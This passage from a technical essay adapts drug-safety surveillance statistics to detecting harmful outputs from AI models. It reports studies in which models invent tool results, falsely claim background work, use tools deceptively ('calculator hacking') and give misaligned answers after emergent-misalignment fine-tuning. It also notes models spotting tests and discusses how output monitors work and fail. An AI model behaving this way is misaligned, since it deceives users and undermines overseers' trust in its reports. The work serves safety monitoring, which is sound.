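| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does it also occur on the previous version? |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Is it more common with a stronger setting? |
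| Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | Has the same request failed on similar models? |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | Has a person checked the output? |

An answer of "Do not know" scores 0. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

Suppose a woman's kidneys fail after she starts a new drug (+2), and two published reports describe the same reaction (+1). Blood tests confirm the failure (+1), her doctors rule out other causes (+2), and she recovers when she stops the drug (+1). Her case scores 7, so the drug is a probable cause. If she took it again and her kidneys failed again, the score would rise to 9 and the drug would be a definite cause.

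Her recovery is a positive dechallenge, and the second failure would be a positive rechallenge. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a positive rechallenge among the strongest types of evidence in drug safety. A dechallenge is weaker evidence because some conditions come and go anyway, and another treatment given at the same time might explain the recovery.

Doctors seldom have evidence from a rechallenge, because it can seriously harm the patient. *Correlation versus Causation?*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine, found a rechallenge in only 15 of 226 reports of liver and bile duct problems. Most of these rechallenges happened because patients took the drug again without medical supervision. The problem returned or worsened in 13 of the 14 cases with a known outcome. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* found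 that only 0.3% of VigiBase reports of skin reactions to traditional medicines in Asia recorded a reaction that returned when the patient took the medicine again.

Other answers are often missing too. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had experts apply the scale to 723 American reports. Treatment dates were missing so often that the experts scored 0 on timing in 99% of cases. The average total was 2.5, which means the drug is only a possible cause.

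Even a recurrence can mislead without a control. *Intolerance upon statin rechallenge* (Kraut, Wierenga and colleagues, 2023) combined trials in which people who had previously had trouble with statins took either a statin or a placebo without knowing which. In the statin group, 36% could not tolerate the treatment, compared with 26% in the placebo group. A doctor who saw only the statin group would blame the drug for every case, although most would probably have occurred without it.

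*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports one of these trials, in which 200 people took either a statin or a placebo during each of six two-month periods, in random order. Their muscle symptoms were no worse on the statin than on the placebo. A deployer can copy this design by sending the same request many times to two versions of a model and having a judge grade the outputs without being told which version produced them.

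### Replaying one request

Replaying a request on the same version with the same settings shows how often it produces the harmful output. Replaying it on the previous version shows whether an update changed that rate, and replaying it with one component changed helps identify the cause. For example, xAI could have replayed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" under each of Grok Imagine's four presets. If nudity had appeared only with "spicy", the preset would have been at least part of the cause.

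A single replay shows little, because the same request can produce different outputs. Friedrich and colleagues tested this on an image model trained without images that their filter labelled unsafe. They ran 256 prompts, most of them adversarial, 16 times each. None of the 16 images was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, while 40% produced both safe and unsafe images and 2% produced only unsafe ones. A harmless request will usually produce harmful outputs far less often than these prompts did. If it does so three times in 1,000, a single replay will produce a harmless output 99.7% of the time, so that result is almost no reason to doubt the user's complaint.

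Suppose the deployer replays the nurse request 1,000 times on the new version and 1,000 times on the old one. The new version produces three pictures that a person confirms are pornographic, and the old version produces none. This is weak evidence that the update made such failures more common. If both versions failed equally often, each of the three failures would be equally likely to come from either version, and all three would come from the new one about one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce no more than one time in 20.

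The two versions could also have the same failure rate. By the rule of three, the old version's true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, the rate observed for the new version. The 95% interval for the new version runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 1,000.

More replays could show whether the new version fails more often than the old one. If both versions were equally likely to fail and were replayed equally often, six failures would all come from the new version only one time in 64. If the new version fails three times in 1,000 and the old one never does, 2,000 replays of each would give the deployer a 55% chance of seeing at least six failures, and 2,700 would give about an 80% chance. The deployer should not count the original complaint as one of the failures, because that complaint is why it chose this request.

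Even a clear result would apply only to this request. The new version might fail more often on nurses and less often on teachers, and users would complain about the nurses. To find out whether the update made the model worse overall, the deployer has to replay a random sample of requests.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

OpenAI does this before releasing a model, with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

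1. Take a random sample of user messages from an existing model's traffic, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Remove everything after the user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automatic audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
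5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. The conversations covered four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour, with GPT-5 as the judge.

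Some of these behaviours, such as helping with a crime, depend on a harmful request. Others are closer to unrequested harm, such as reinforcing a delusion or falsely claiming to be working in the background. The table gives some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
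| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the models tested was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. But it predicted that encouragement of emotional reliance would fall slightly, when it rose 2.5-fold. This error is serious because users who enjoy relying on a chatbot are unlikely to complain about it.

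Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the method and registered a second set about six weeks after the release. No one on the team had looked at the results by then, so the forecasts were still a fair test.

They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was one of OpenAI's usual test suites, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation, which used a random sample of ordinary conversations, predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times out of 13. The test suite did so 7 times out of 13.

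The second simple method was to assume that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation's forecast was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 others. A method that predicts no change will do badly on rates that change, and nobody knows in advance which rates those will be, so this result does not show that the simulation is better when it matters. The simulation seems more useful as a warning of large changes than as a precise estimate of every rate.

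### Calculator hacking and the accuracy of replays

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period. Their automatic audit detected calculator hacking when they later ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the company already knew about.

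The forecast for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. To find out why the forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. The replays often failed to reproduce the rates in real traffic, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

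Replaying a model on its own traffic serves the same purpose as the placebo in the statin trials, because it shows what the procedure produces when nothing has changed. A deployer should do this before trusting any other replay. It would also be sensible to compare the new version's replays with the old version's replays rather than with the old version's live traffic, since replaying will distort both sets in many of the same ways.

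Another advantage of replays is that models recognise them as tests less often than they do ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it classified 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary test suites. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to change its behaviour in a replay.

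Replaying an AI agent can cause harm, because the agent might delete files or send messages. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, giving the second model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. Another model, trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the second model lacked these aids.

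### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations that users have agreed to make public. WildChat contains a million of these from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write a new final reply to 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

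Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking on WildChat, at a rate similar to that in real use, so old conversations can reveal new faults. But 95% of the paper's forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, a margin too wide for most decisions.

WildChat did worst on six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest, but the exact multiple is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six. Larger errors are still plausible, since about 67% of the conversations had no more than two user messages and few resembled work with an agent.

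Public conversations, unlike private logs, also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations on 15 models from four companies, although they acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models. Outsiders who replay conversations through a company's developer interface may bypass filters that protect users of its app. Sheahan and Carroll avoided this problem for OpenAI's models in their main test by including the full set of safeguards.

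None of these replays separated harmless requests from harmful ones. A deployer could easily do this by adding a judge for the requests, as it would when grading traffic.

### Harms that replays miss

Replays reveal only failures that are common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million outputs a day, a harmful behaviour at that limit would produce 500 harmful outputs a day. A deployer could lower the limit for harms it already has reason to expect by replaying more of the conversations where they are likely and adjusting for the uneven sampling.

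Harms that build up over many messages are harder to catch. Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply in a conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the old model calmly discouraged a user's delusion for 50 messages, the new model continues from those messages and has only one reply in which to make things worse. In real use, the new model might have started to flatter the user at the third message.

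Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. This is only weak evidence that short simulations are enough for delusions, which affected only about 5 in 100,000 replies, so an average over many behaviours could easily hide a problem with them. Longer simulations also need another model to play the user, and that simulated user may not respond to flattery as Allan Brooks did over nearly a month.

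Old conversations also contain no requests for a new feature, such as Grok's "spicy" preset when it launched, so the deployer has to write its own harmless requests to test the feature.

### Changing only the training data

An update can change many things at once, so even a convincing replay may not show which of them caused a harm. Researchers can isolate one possible cause by training several models that differ in only that respect. Friedrich and colleagues did this with unsafe training images. Their main results came up earlier, but the separate counts show how little the experiment can establish about harmless requests:

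| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Unsafe outputs, 1,000 harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, 9,000 adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 million | 12 | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 8 million | 9 | 22.8% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 6 | 23.8% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 14 | 26.0% |
| 5% | 8 million | 10 | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 9 million | 5 | 29.2% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 15 | 29.0% |

The training data clearly affects the results on adversarial prompts. On harmless prompts, however, one of the two models with the most unsafe training data had the lowest count and the other had the highest. Counts that average ten will fall between 4 and 17 about 95% of the time by chance alone, so chance is enough to explain these differences.

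Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe training data has no visible effect on ordinary users. But they acknowledge that judge errors could explain the whole 1%, and that a small real effect could be hidden among those errors.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags nine harmless pictures in every 1,000, and a model trained on clean data makes one unsafe picture in every 1,000. If unsafe training data tripled the true rate, the number of flagged pictures per 1,000 would rise only from 10 to 12. The researchers would need about 43,000 harmless prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Their comparison of the clean model with the two models trained on 9.6% unsafe data rules out an effect as large as the one on adversarial prompts. But the results are compatible with an increase of up to 0.6 percentage points, which would mean 600,000 more unsafe pictures a day for a service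 that makes 100 million.

Researchers could learn more by looking at the 71 flagged pictures that the seven models produced from harmless prompts, which would take only a few minutes. Friedrich and colleagues have made the pictures available to other researchers on request. Checking the other 6,929 for missed cases would probably take no more than a day or two.

They also fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four of their classifiers rated safe. The unsafe share of the cleanest model's output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Most of the test prompts were adversarial, so the increase doesn't measure unrequested harm, but it shows that a routine update can make a model less safe even when its training data looks harmless.

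### Emergent misalignment

The evidence that training can cause unrequested harm is better for text models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. It sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice, such as suggesting a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who said they were bored.

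GPT-4o fine-tuned on flawed code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions. Two comparison models showed almost none of this behaviour. One was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code but with the requests changed so that users asked for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, and it also mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user.

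Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

These experiments show that narrow training can cause harmful answers to harmless questions, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial products. The researchers chose bad training data on purpose, whereas a careful deployer would try to remove it. Some could still remain, especially if a deployer fine-tunes a model on unchecked logs. A company that trains a model to write code would test that code, but might never check how the model responds to a bored user. Replaying a random sample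 of all kinds of conversations would be much more likely to reveal harmful answers than testing code alone.

The damage also seems repairable. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. A deployer could check such a repair by replaying the same harmless requests before and after it.

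## Repeated monitoring and when to raise an alarm

A replay compares two versions of a model once. A deployer that monitors a live product repeats the comparison every week, and ordinary significance tests do not account for the repetition. Suppose a deployer grades a fresh sample of outputs each week and raises an alarm whenever the harm rate exceeds a threshold that chance alone would exceed one week in 20. If the true harm rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

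Testing the running total lowers the chance of a false alarm over 52 weeks only to between a quarter and a third, because successive tests share most of their data, and the chance keeps rising for as long as the monitoring continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An ordinary test with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when they ran it once on each set of tosses, but when they reran it after every toss, the share of false alarms soon passed 10% and kept climbing.

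The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests, which gives each of 52 weekly tests about 0.1%. This is stricter than necessary because the tests use overlapping data. It also works badly when monitoring has no end date, since later tests must get ever smaller shares.

### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

In 2005 the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans with about nine million members, began checking new vaccines every week, and its researchers needed a better remedy. They started with the sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers use to monitor production. It compares the hypothesis that the rate is unchanged with the hypothesis that it has risen by a specified amount, and raises an alarm when the data favour the second strongly enough.

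The result depends heavily on the size of the increase being tested for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that the researchers tested one new vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, and got contradictory answers. Suppose they expected 100 cases and saw 120. That count is about 6.5 times as probable under a 20% increase as under no increase, but about 20 million times as probable under no increase as under a doubling. Someone who tested only for a doubling would therefore call the vaccine safe.

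The maximised version of the test (MaxSPRT), which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011, uses whichever increase fits the data best. It applies to Poisson counts, meaning counts of rare events that occur independently of one another. If c is the count so far and m is the count expected at the usual rate, the statistic is:

**LLR = c × ln(c/m) − (c − m)**

LLR stands for log likelihood ratio, and analysts set it to zero when c is not above m. For example, suppose an image generator's old version made one harmful picture, confirmed by a person, in every 50,000 that the deployer sampled. The deployer has now sampled 200,000 pictures from the new version, so it expects 4 harmful ones (m), and it has found 12 (c). The LLR is 12 × ln(3) − 8, or about 5.2, so the data are about 180 times as probable if the rate has tripled as if it has not changed.

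The deployer compares this statistic with a critical value fixed in advance. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated values that keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over the whole period of monitoring, however often the analyst checks the data. The value depends on the maximum length of monitoring, measured in expected events. It is 3.47 for a limit of 10 expected events and 3.63 for a limit of 20, so a statistic of 5.2 is enough for an alarm in either case. With the limit of 20, 11 harmful pictures would have been enough. A single ordinary test would have required 9, so checking every week adds only two to the number needed.

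In this example, a limit of 20 expected events means grading up to a million pictures. Kulldorff and Silva's results then imply the following:

| True harm rate, compared with the old version | Chance of an alarm | Average number of pictures graded before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 45% | 430,000 |
| 2 times | 92% | 350,000 |
| 3 times | Nearly 100% | 130,000 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest of these increases, the deployer would have to be willing to grade 2.5 million pictures. The critical value would rise only to 3.82.

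MaxSPRT can raise an alarm after a single event, if the event comes early enough. *Data Needs for Signal Refinement* (Lieu, 2010) describes a case of appendicitis when only 25 doses of a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) had been given. The expected count was 0.009, and the statistic of 3.73 narrowly exceeded the critical value of 3.68. Nearly two years later there had been 19 cases, compared with 16.4 expected, and the statistic had fallen to 0.2.

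Requiring a minimum number of events before raising an alarm prevents alarms based on very few early events. It also permits a lower critical value, because early chance alarms no longer use up part of the 5% false-alarm probability. With a minimum of three events and a limit of 20 expected events, the critical value falls from 3.63 to 3.29. The test is then slightly more likely to detect a doubled rate and detects it slightly sooner. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six events.

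### One real vaccine signal and nine false ones

In 2007 the Vaccine Safety Datalink began weekly checks on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Researchers counted seizures in the 42 days after vaccination and compared them with earlier rates among children who had received the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with or without a separate chickenpox vaccine. MaxSPRT raised an alarm after about 43,000 doses.

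*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports the follow-up, which compared 83,107 children who had the combined vaccine with 376,354 who had two separate injections on the same day. Seizures were about twice as common in the combined group on days 7 to 10 after vaccination (ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra fever seizure for every 2,300 doses. Reviewers who did not know which vaccine a child had received read 451 medical records and confirmed 87% of the cases as fever seizures.

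The follow-up included the doses that had set off the alarm, so it was not a fully independent test. But the researchers also compared days 7 to 10 with later days in the same children's records, and again found nearly double the risk. Differences between the two groups of families could not explain that result. The government's vaccine advisers had already dropped their preference for the combined vaccine in February 2008, after hearing the preliminary findings.

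Most alarms were false. In the first three years, the network monitored 30 pairs of a vaccine and a possible harm and got ten signals, but only this one proved real. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) also report this in *Active surveillance for adverse events*. MaxSPRT limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for each pair, so 30 pairs should produce about 1.5 false alarms by chance. Lieu attributes three of the nine false signals to chance and the other six to faulty data or unsuitable comparisons. In one of the six, a single health plan recorded three times the expected number of cases of ataxia (loss of coordination) in children, but staff had miscoded 20 of the 21 cases.

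MaxSPRT does not protect against such errors because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, it treats the baseline rate as known exactly. In the picture example, suppose the old version's rate of one in 50,000 came from 10 harmful pictures in a sample of 500,000. The 95% interval for that count is about 4.8 to 18.4, so the expected count for the new version could be as high as 7.4 instead of 4. The statistic would then be 1.2, far too low for an alarm. Lieu describes a signal for allergic reactions to the HPV vaccine that disappeared when analysts allowed for the small number of historical cases. A deployer can often avoid this problem by grading more of the old version's logged outputs before monitoring begins.

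### Searching a hierarchy of harms

MaxSPRT tests one harm chosen in advance. As with complaint forms, the category can be too broad to reveal a narrow harm or too narrow to collect enough cases. Tree-based scan statistics, which Kulldorff proposed in 2003, test narrow and broad categories at the same time.

The analyst arranges the outcomes in a tree, with specific diagnoses as leaves and organ systems as large branches. For each leaf and branch, a program compares the observed count c with the expected count m. If C is the total count over the whole tree, scaled so that the expected counts also add up to C, the score is:

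**score = c × ln(c/m) + (C − c) × ln[(C − c)/(C − m)]**

This is equivalent to the formula in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*. A branch scores only if its ratio of observed to expected events is higher than the ratio for the rest of the tree.

To find out whether the highest score is surprising, the program creates thousands of random datasets in which every branch has its expected share of events. It searches each one as thoroughly as it searched the real data and records the highest score. If the real data's highest score exceeds 95% of these scores, the analyst has a signal. This comparison accounts for the number of places searched, including the overlap between branches and their leaves.

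A deployer could build a similar tree of output harms. Suppose a new model version has produced 100 harmful outputs of all kinds, and the "unrequested nudity" branch has three leaves:

| Harm | Expected | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity of real people | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Nudity of invented people | 4 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Nudity in drawings and cartoons | 4 | 9 | 2.4 |
| All unrequested nudity | 12 | 24 | 5.5 |

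Even the highest-scoring leaf, drawings and cartoons, is weak evidence. At least nine cases would occur by chance about one time in 50, so a search of 50 categories would be likely to find something as unusual. For the whole branch, at least 24 cases would occur by chance only about one time in 1,600. A search of 50 categories would have at most about a 3% probability of finding anything that unusual by chance, so the deployer should raise an alarm.

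The method works on very large trees. *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) reports a search of more than 60,000 possible adverse events. Some versions also search for periods with unusually many events, such as the second week after vaccination. In *Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses*, Yih, Fireman and Maro (2023) found a cluster of delayed rashes and allergic reactions after the Moderna booster, which doctors had already seen with that vaccine. They also found clusters of COVID-19 itself in the first ten days, before the boosters had started to work, which shows that a cluster can be real even when the product didn't cause the harm.

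The tree could also hold products instead of harms. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* describes how New York City's health department searches a family tree of germs for branches that are suddenly growing. A deployer could arrange its model versions, features and presets in a similar tree to find out whether a problem affects one preset or a whole family of models.

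Tree scans are less reliable when the baseline contains no events. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, cites simulations in which zero counts in the baseline led to too many false alarms. For a harm that no earlier version has produced, it is simpler for the deployer to investigate the first confirmed case than to run a scan.

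### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

MaxSPRT requires a planned end date, but a deployer may want to monitor a model for as long as people use it. Anytime-valid tests suit this purpose because they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the analyst checks after every output and stops whenever they like.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for monitoring deployed models calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate before release. As labelled results arrive after release, it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate so far, which remains valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The method therefore allows for uncertainty in the baseline and avoids alarms over changes that make little difference to the error rate.

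In one experiment, researchers trained a model to read clean handwritten digits and then gave it altered ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently cause an alarm. Shifting them did, although that alteration looks the least serious to a person. A monitor that reacted to any change in the input would have raised an alarm for all three.

Detecting rare harms takes far more data than these experiments used. In some of them, the baseline came from 1,000 labelled examples. Even if none of the 1,000 were harmful, the true rate could still be 0.3% by the rule of three. That is 150 times the one-in-50,000 rate in the picture example.

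The running average also reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose a model behaves normally for 52 weeks and its harm rate then doubles. The average takes another 52 weeks to reach 1.5 times the normal rate. One solution is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any test does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which is that false alarms come at least 100 weeks apart on average if each test has a 1% error rate. Either way, a deployer should start a new test whenever it releases a new version.

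### Reducing the number of human labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that someone eventually learns whether each labelled output was right. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a test that needs no true labels from production, but such methods depend on assumptions about the model that are hard to check. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues use a judge to label most of the outputs and people to label a few. They then use the human labels to correct the judge's errors, as a deployer would when estimating a harm rate. A poor judge delays the alarm but does not raise the permitted rate of false alarms.

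They tested this on a small language model that answered questions. At each step, one question had a human label and a judge labelled 15 more. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a test that used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it raised the alarm at step 450 on average.

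The saving is modest, and all these alarms came long after the problem began. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further. The method would struggle with rare harms, because humans label only one random output per step, and it would almost never be harmful. The deployer would again have to sample more heavily where harm is likely.

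### Stopping one bad output

Some research on "online monitoring" addresses the different problem of stopping a harmful output while the model is still producing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple method in which a second model scores the unfinished output after each step, and the monitor intervenes as soon as the score falls below a threshold. The researchers used labelled examples to set the threshold so that the monitor would interrupt no more than a chosen share of safe outputs.

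They compared this method with more complicated monitors based on sequential tests, using solutions to mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and a set of single exchanges. The simple method was competitive at finding bad outputs and found them sooner. On the mathematics problems, it typically intervened about halfway through the solution. The scoring model mattered more than the choice of monitor. With a scoring model trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful single exchanges, but with a general safety classifier it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

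The researchers tested false-alarm limits of 5% and above. At a 5% limit, a service that produces 100 million harmless outputs a day would interrupt up to 5 million of them. A limit of one in 100,000 would be more practical, but their formula then requires at least 99,999 labelled safe examples. At that limit, the service would probably also miss many more harmful outputs.

Other monitors are designed to intervene even earlier. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a reply will be harmful from the model's internal state after it has produced one token (a word or part of a word). It mostly outperformed competing methods, but was less accurate on datasets other than the one it was trained on. It may therefore miss kinds of harm that nobody has anticipated.

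Neither monitor can detect a change in the harm rate by itself. Each intervention concerns one output, and a large service will have some interventions every day even when nothing has changed. The deployer has to count interventions and test the count for changes over time. It should also count the harmful outputs that still reach users. If an update doubles the number of harmful pictures a model makes, and a better filter halves the share that gets through, users will see as many as before, and only the count taken before filtering would show that the model had become worse.

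### What moves the baseline

An alarm means that the count has risen above what the baseline predicts. This can happen when the model is no worse than before:

| Change | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New judge | The new judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and the old one caught 45%, so the count doubles | Regrade old outputs with the new judge |
| New mix of users | More people use the chatbot for emotional support | Calculate expected counts separately for each kind of use |
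| New feature | A video preset has no history | Test it separately against a fixed limit |
| Silent update | The model now makes four pictures per request instead of one | Count harm per picture and record the date of every change |

Vaccine researchers have met the first problem. Davis describes an early trial run in which a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the older one, although it actually caused fewer. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures by the time they introduced the newer vaccine.

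A change in the mix of users can greatly increase the overall rate of harmful outputs, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot produces 10 harmful outputs in every 100,000 conversations about personal problems and 1 in every 100,000 other conversations. If personal conversations grow from 10% of the total to 30%, the overall rate rises from 1.9 to 3.7 per 100,000. The deployer would be wrong to blame the latest version, but it should not dismiss the alarm, because harmful outputs are now nearly twice as frequent.

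A deployer that builds on another company's model may not hear about updates to that model. Its judge may also be another company's model, which can change without notice. Even a deployer that controls its own model can overlook a change to the model's instructions or filters, since the version number may stay the same.

Two fixed collections would help to find the cause. The deployer could keep several hundred human-labelled outputs, including many harmful ones, and have the judge grade them again every week. If the grades change, the judge has changed. The deployer could also save requests that have sometimes produced harmful outputs and replay them every week through the live product. If the judge's grades on the first collection are steady but the replays produce more harmful outputs, the model or its settings have probably changed. If both are steady, users are most likely asking for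 different things, though the model may also have developed a fault that the saved requests do not trigger.

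## Testing and ranking signals

A deployer that screens hundreds of combinations of product and harm will probably get more alarms than its staff can investigate. It needs to know how many alarms are likely to be real, how many harms the screen misses, and which alarms to investigate first. Drug safety researchers have studied the first two questions by testing their statistics on cases where they already know, or believe they know, whether the drug causes the harm.

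### Reference sets

A reference set is a list of drug-harm pairs, some of which experts accept as real reactions and others they believe are unrelated. Researchers use the reports in a database to score each pair, then check whether the real reactions score higher. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a review of methods that use health records, found that 16 of 19 studies with numerical results gave the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

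One widely used reference set covers four serious conditions, including acute liver injury and heart attack. It has 165 related and 234 unrelated drug-condition pairs, according to *A method to combine signals from spontaneous reporting systems*. In 2013, researchers used a reference set from the same American project to test the usual screening statistics on the FDA's drug reports. The statistics were reasonably accurate, and methods that accounted for masking and for confounding by patients' other drugs and illnesses did better than those that did not. Some harms were easier to detect than others, so the researchers suggested monitoring certain harms with other kinds of data.

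A European project called PROTECT tested 15 algorithms, based on five disproportionality statistics, on 220 products in seven databases, four of which belonged to drug companies. The researchers ran every algorithm at monthly intervals and checked the results against a list of known reactions. Performance depended heavily on the choice of threshold, but the choice of statistic made little difference to the best performance they could achieve. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which summarises the project's advice, analysts can choose a statistic mainly because it is easy to use and interpret, and should set the threshold by weighing how early the signals come, how many there are, and how much work they create.

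PROTECT also found that analysing reports separately by age group or country worked better than combining the groups into one adjusted figure. For example, in 2004 VigiBase as a whole gave no signal for the drug olanzapine and slow heartbeat, but people aged 12 to 17 and 18 to 44 had disproportionately many reports of this pair. A deployer could similarly screen complaints separately by language or by preset, although each extra group raises the chance of a false alarm.

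An algorithm's absolute performance depended on the database, so a deployer cannot assume that a method will be as accurate on the complaints it receives as it was on drug reports. Performance also changed with time. Hammad and colleagues explain that signals become less likely to be real as a drug ages, partly because reports accumulate from a wider range of patients and publicity affects what people report. This change may matter less for generators, whose versions often last only months.

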